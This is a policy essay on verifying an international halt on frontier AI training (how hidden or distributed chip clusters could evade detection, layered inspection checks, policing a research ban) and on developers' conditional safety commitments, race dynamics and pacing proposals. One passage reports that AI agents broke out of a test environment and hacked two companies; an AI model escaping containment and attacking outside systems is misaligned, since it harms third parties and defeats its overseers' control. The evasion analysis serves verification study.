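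| Chips | $10^{24}$ (MIRI's limit) | $10^{25}$ | $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

The largest site that might stay hidden could therefore exceed any of these limits within a year. MIRI's limit is by far the hardest to enforce, because even 1,000 chips, too few for satellites to find reliably, could exceed it in a month.

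These times assume that the chips are all in one place, run without long interruptions and are used only for a single training run. A real project would also need many experiments first. But an H100 can work about twice as fast with less precise arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume this speed and 50% use of capacity, which would cut the 290 days to about 117. No one knows how many operations it would take to build superintelligence, so reaching $10^{27}$ would break a rule but might not produce anything catastrophic.

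Better algorithms would change the result most. If the number of operations needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in about two years 10,000 chips could do in 290 days what now takes 100,000. In about four years 1,000 chips would be enough, and in eight years 16 would be, which is the number the draft lets anyone own without monitoring. If a research ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.12, a tenfold reduction would take about 20 years instead of two. Over a halt lasting decades, the research ban matters at least as much as the search for chips.

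A violator could also spread the chips over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to spot from above than one large site. If slow connections between sites halved the share of capacity in use to 20%, $10^{27}$ operations would take about 580 days.

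But more sites also mean more people who know the secret. If each of the hundred sites has an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance that all stay hidden is 13%. Finding one wouldn't necessarily reveal the others, but it would give investigators staff to question and chips to trace. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for buildings. Tracking would help against both large sites and scattered ones.

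### Checking declared chips in layers

A government that can't hide enough chips might misuse the ones it has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a violation has to get past all of them.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Existing chips may be hackable |
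| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Both sides must trust the devices |
| Sensors | Inspectors compare power use with declared work and rerun parts of it | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Loyal staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the others | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

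The checks have to establish that declared work is what its owner says it is, that it follows the rules, that declared chips do nothing else, and that no large undeclared cluster exists. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. If inspectors catch 99% of violations on declared chips but only 30% of hidden clusters, the overall detection rate is about 30%.

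Extra layers help less if they tend to fail together, as copies of one AI model do. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same staff, so a small and loyal team could defeat both at once. Governments could also set up these two layers soonest. The technical layers need much more work, and the record of security hardware is not reassuring. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel.

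Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, connecting chips closely in groups of 128 but allowing very little data in and out of each group. That would be enough to answer users' questions in text, but not to train a large model across many groups.

Baker's team designed these layers for activities that use thousands of chips for months. They think it's probably not viable to prevent violations at a fixed level of computing power indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last much longer, so their draft also restricts research.

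### Checking a ban on research

Research leaves even fewer traces than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft lets anyone keep twice that much unmonitored, so a researcher could make similar discoveries without owning a cluster that inspectors must know about.

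Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Eight deal with secret projects, twelve with organizations known to have the necessary skills, and five with the use of declared chips. The other three are meant to keep capable AI systems, algorithms and data from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most useful against secret projects, and suggests an American programme for reporting financial fraud as a model. That programme pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over \$2 billion since 2010.

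Inspectors could also review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team would then have trouble using its discoveries on the largest clusters, but the review would not affect a team with its own large hidden cluster. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for this reason.

The ban on research is easier to police while progress depends on people, because only thousands or tens of thousands of them have the relevant skills. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level. However, AI companies are automating this work. Once AI systems can do the research alone, a violator will need only chips and a copy of a capable model, not human researchers who might report the violation.

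### Critics who call it infeasible or dangerous

Some critics doubt that governments would ever adopt or enforce such a treaty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines, from the standpoint of Chinese politics, a similar proposal called *A Narrow Path* from the campaign group ControlAI. It argues that the proposal mostly leaves out political enforcement and incentives. MIRI's draft covers incentives between states in more detail, but it also relies on each government to control its own companies and officials.

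The proponents agree that the political will doesn't exist today. MIRI argues that many policies lack political will until a crisis or a public movement creates it, and proposes starting with smaller steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about major training runs and test ways to verify limits, and only after that negotiate a binding agreement.

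*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that some nations might be reckless enough to go ahead despite a ban, and calls for strict enforcement modelled partly on weapons treaties. These treaties have a mixed record. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections that the other side can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

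Other critics fear that, if the treaty worked, a government that tracks chips, reads training code and questions researchers could use the same powers for political repression. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the alternative worse, because an obedient superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. Their answer is most persuasive to readers who think somebody might control superintelligence. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI expects, the case for accepting surveillance has to rest on preventing extinction.

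The provision for military strikes also risks war. Scher and colleagues argue that frightened governments would attack such projects with or without a treaty, and that clear rules make an attack less likely to be needed and less likely to spread. But a non-member hasn't agreed to those rules and may treat a strike as an act of war. A strike based on bad intelligence could also start a conflict over a site that contained nothing illegal.

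The opposite complaint is that the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that broke the agreement could start training at once, whereas if members destroyed their chips and factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version to preserve the uses of existing AI and make the treaty easier to accept.

Delay makes every version harder. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient "if implemented today", and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the phrase in the version they published under the same title the following July. If algorithms have improved at their usual rate since the November draft, $10^{24}$ operations can now train a model that would then have taken $3 \times 10^{24}$, the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. The technical body could lower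 the limit to compensate, but inspectors would then have to find even smaller clusters.

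## Safety commitments that depend on what rival developers do

Governments have not agreed on any limits of this kind, so most of the restraint in AI development still comes from the developers. The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards each ability requires. Some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's commitments depend on how careful their competitors are.

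### What the frameworks promise

When it announced the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

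OpenAI was still applying this framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model with a Critical level of cyberattack ability. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's safety commitments used to be unconditional. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the company's earlier policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI ability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version now in force, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have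 AI search the logs for threats. The much stricter industry-wide recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic does commit to more. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automating AI research.

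| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own precautions match or exceed theirs |
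| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are all careful, so neither covers a careless competitor who is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but that leaves the choice to the company. If it went ahead at a time of high industry-wide risk because rivals' models were dangerous anyway, it would have to publish its reasoning. If that argument played a major role in the decision, its board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company would have to approve.

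The second commitment therefore applies only if every competitor is careful and proves it to Anthropic. If four competitors are all careful and each has an independent 80% chance of proving it, the commitment applies only 41% of the time.

These clauses may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic says it is still working out what follows from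 meeting the threshold.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection, and that its own decision to adopt them might depend on whether others did.

### Protection for careful firms, or a release for everyone

Anthropic argues for making safety commitments conditional because the danger depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Conditions are meant to keep careful developers from falling behind less careful ones in this way.

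On the opposite reading, a single careless firm releases all the others from their promises. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. After Anthropic's rewrite, the blogger thezvi asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Simple arithmetic helps to compare the two readings. Suppose there are five developers, and each might independently cause a catastrophe. If developer $i$ does so with probability $p_i$, the total risk is

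$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{5}(1-p_i).$$

Let a careful developer run a risk of 0.1% and a careless one a risk of 10%.

| Careless developers | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 19.2% |
| 3 | 27.2% |
| 4 | 34.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% |

Partial compliance helps greatly here. Four careful firms cut the total risk from 41% to 10.4%, even though the fifth does nothing. The fifth then accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. Making the other four perfectly safe would lower the total only to 10%, while halving the fifth firm's risk would lower it to 5.4%.

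If the four careful firms had all made their care conditional on everyone else's, one careless firm could raise the total risk from 10.4% to 41.0% by leading the others to abandon their care. That response is unjustified as long as the risks are independent, because each firm's care lowers the total whatever the others do. A firm that becomes careful while its four rivals remain careless still reduces the total from 41.0% to 34.5%.

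Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the claim that a careful firm makes its rivals safer by staying at the frontier. Four careless rivals have a combined risk of 34.4%. If the fifth firm pauses, it adds no risk of its own. If it continues at a risk of 0.1%, it reduces the total risk as long as its influence lowers the rivals' combined risk by a tenth of a percentage point. But if it relaxes its safeguards to keep up and its own risk rises to 10%, its influence has to lower their combined risk to 27.1% to offset the risk it adds, which is equivalent to making one of the four perfectly safe. The claim is plausible for a firm that stays careful, but much harder to believe for one that has used its clause to relax its safeguards.

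OpenAI's conditions limit the damage, but they apply to one firm's decision at a time. Suppose one rival is careless and a careful firm relaxes its safeguards, raising its own risk from 0.1% to 1%. The firm is still ten times safer than the rival, and the total risk rises only from 10.4% to 11.2%, which the firm might not consider a meaningful increase. If all four careful firms reason this way, the total risk reaches 13.5%.

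A conditional promise can also work as a threat, because a firm tempted to cut corners might hold back if it knew that the others would then cut corners too. Like the punishments that support some robust equilibria, this threat deters a firm only if it expects the others to notice and cares about the result of their cutting corners.

### How a race ties the risks together

Competition can also make careful firms less careful, even if their commitments have no clause that lets them relax when a rival does. Suppose each of the four careful firms moves some fraction of the way from its own level of risk to the careless firm's.

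| How far the careful firms move | Risk at each of them | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| A tenth of the way | 1.1% | 13.9% |
| Half the way | 5.05% | 26.8% |
| All the way | 10% | 41.0% |

The accidents themselves can still be independent in this table. What competition links is how much risk each firm chooses to run.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of how teams racing to build AI choose between safety and speed. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c_i$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and picks a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $c_i-s_i$ wins the race. The winner's AI is safe with probability $s_i$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where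 $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can win by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$. This is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up therefore holds back only if

$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

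A leader that is far ahead can be perfectly safe and still win. If the gap is smaller than $e$, the leader has to take risks to stay ahead, and even in the safest equilibrium the chance of disaster is $1-\Delta/e$. Averaged over all possible capabilities, this gives:

| Enmity relative to the range of capabilities ($e/\mu$) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 22% |
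| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

Here an extra team makes the whole race more dangerous because it tends to narrow the gap between the leading teams, whereas in the earlier sum one more careful developer would add only its own 0.1% to the total.

Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk in the middle row falls from 42% to zero for two teams and from 67% to 60% for five. A leader that can't see how close its rivals are doesn't cut safety because its lead is narrow. But promises like Anthropic's can't take effect without evidence about rivals' safeguards. Outside evaluators would therefore do most good by reporting how careful a firm is without revealing its capability.

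The percentages come from a deliberately simplified model and don't predict anything about real companies. One objection is that only the winner's AI matters in the model, while real developers release competing systems side by side and can do well in second place. When firms mind losing less, $e$ is lower and the race is safer.

Another objection is that safety may help a firm compete. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The evidence is his own account of his company, and he concedes that the effect is strongest for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

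Firms may also slow down after a scare. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was unilateral, although it followed OpenAI's own failure and not a rival's.

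### Proposals to slow everyone at once

A firm that fears falling behind if it slows down alone can ask for a rule that slows its competitors too. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026).

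SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei. They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers. They asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for a slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed that aim in its own statement, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

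Amodei went further in September with an essay that proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Axios reported in December that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

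The November essay outlines a law with five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test and audit the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would apply to AI that helps to build its successors. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model for that work.
- The government could block training that it considered too risky.

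Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His plan therefore requires much less than MIRI's draft treaty does.

### What is voluntary and what is law

Most of the restraint in place at the start of December 2026 was voluntary:

| Measure | Who has adopted it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional clauses in safety frameworks | OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary |
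| White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies | Voluntary |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary |
| A 14-day version of the speed limit | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Pause in the general release of new advanced models | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Requirements under California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act | Developers covered by those laws | Law |
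| Amodei's five-part framework | Nobody yet as a whole | Proposed law |

President Trump and six AI companies signed a "super intelligence" safety accord in September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules, and Basu (2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

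Inside evaluators are the best recent evidence that good practice can spread without a law. Anthropic committed to them in September without waiting for anyone else, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups that would do similar work at OpenAI. But between those two announcements the accord had called for similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the White House rather than to Anthropic. One of the four groups, METR, also examines Anthropic. An evaluator with inside access to both companies could give each the evidence about the other that conditional promises require.

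*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures catch up. The 14-day limit applies to Anthropic's own research and, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), is already in effect inside the company. If no rival follows, Anthropic loses sales and time, and it can drop the pause or the limit whenever it chooses.

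OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond what existing laws require. OpenAI can change those practices when it likes.

### The charge of regulatory capture

According to the same December report by Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company is trying to shape the rules to suit itself. Rules that slow every developer equally would help the leader stay ahead, and the cost of audits and evaluators is hardest on small firms. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

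Other critics share the suspicion but want more regulation than Trump does. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself.

Anthropic's support for a law doesn't reveal its motive, because a company that sincerely believed it couldn't stay careful unless its rivals did too would ask for a law that binds them, and so would one that wanted to hold them back. The details of a bill, such as who chooses the evaluators and which firms are exempt, would be better evidence. In its policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which is some evidence that it isn't trying to hold rivals back. Whatever the motive, the plan has had little success so far. Terry (2026), in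 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

An American law could stop American developers from relaxing their safety commitments because a rival had, but Chinese developers could ignore its speed limit. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, and each wait shortened the American leader's lead by the full length of the wait, the lead would run out during the third wait of 90 days or the fourth of 60. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the leader could continue its research with older models during each wait, and because followers learn partly from what the leader publishes. Even so, a limit that American firms could tolerate for one or two generations of models might not last for several more unless China adopted something similar.
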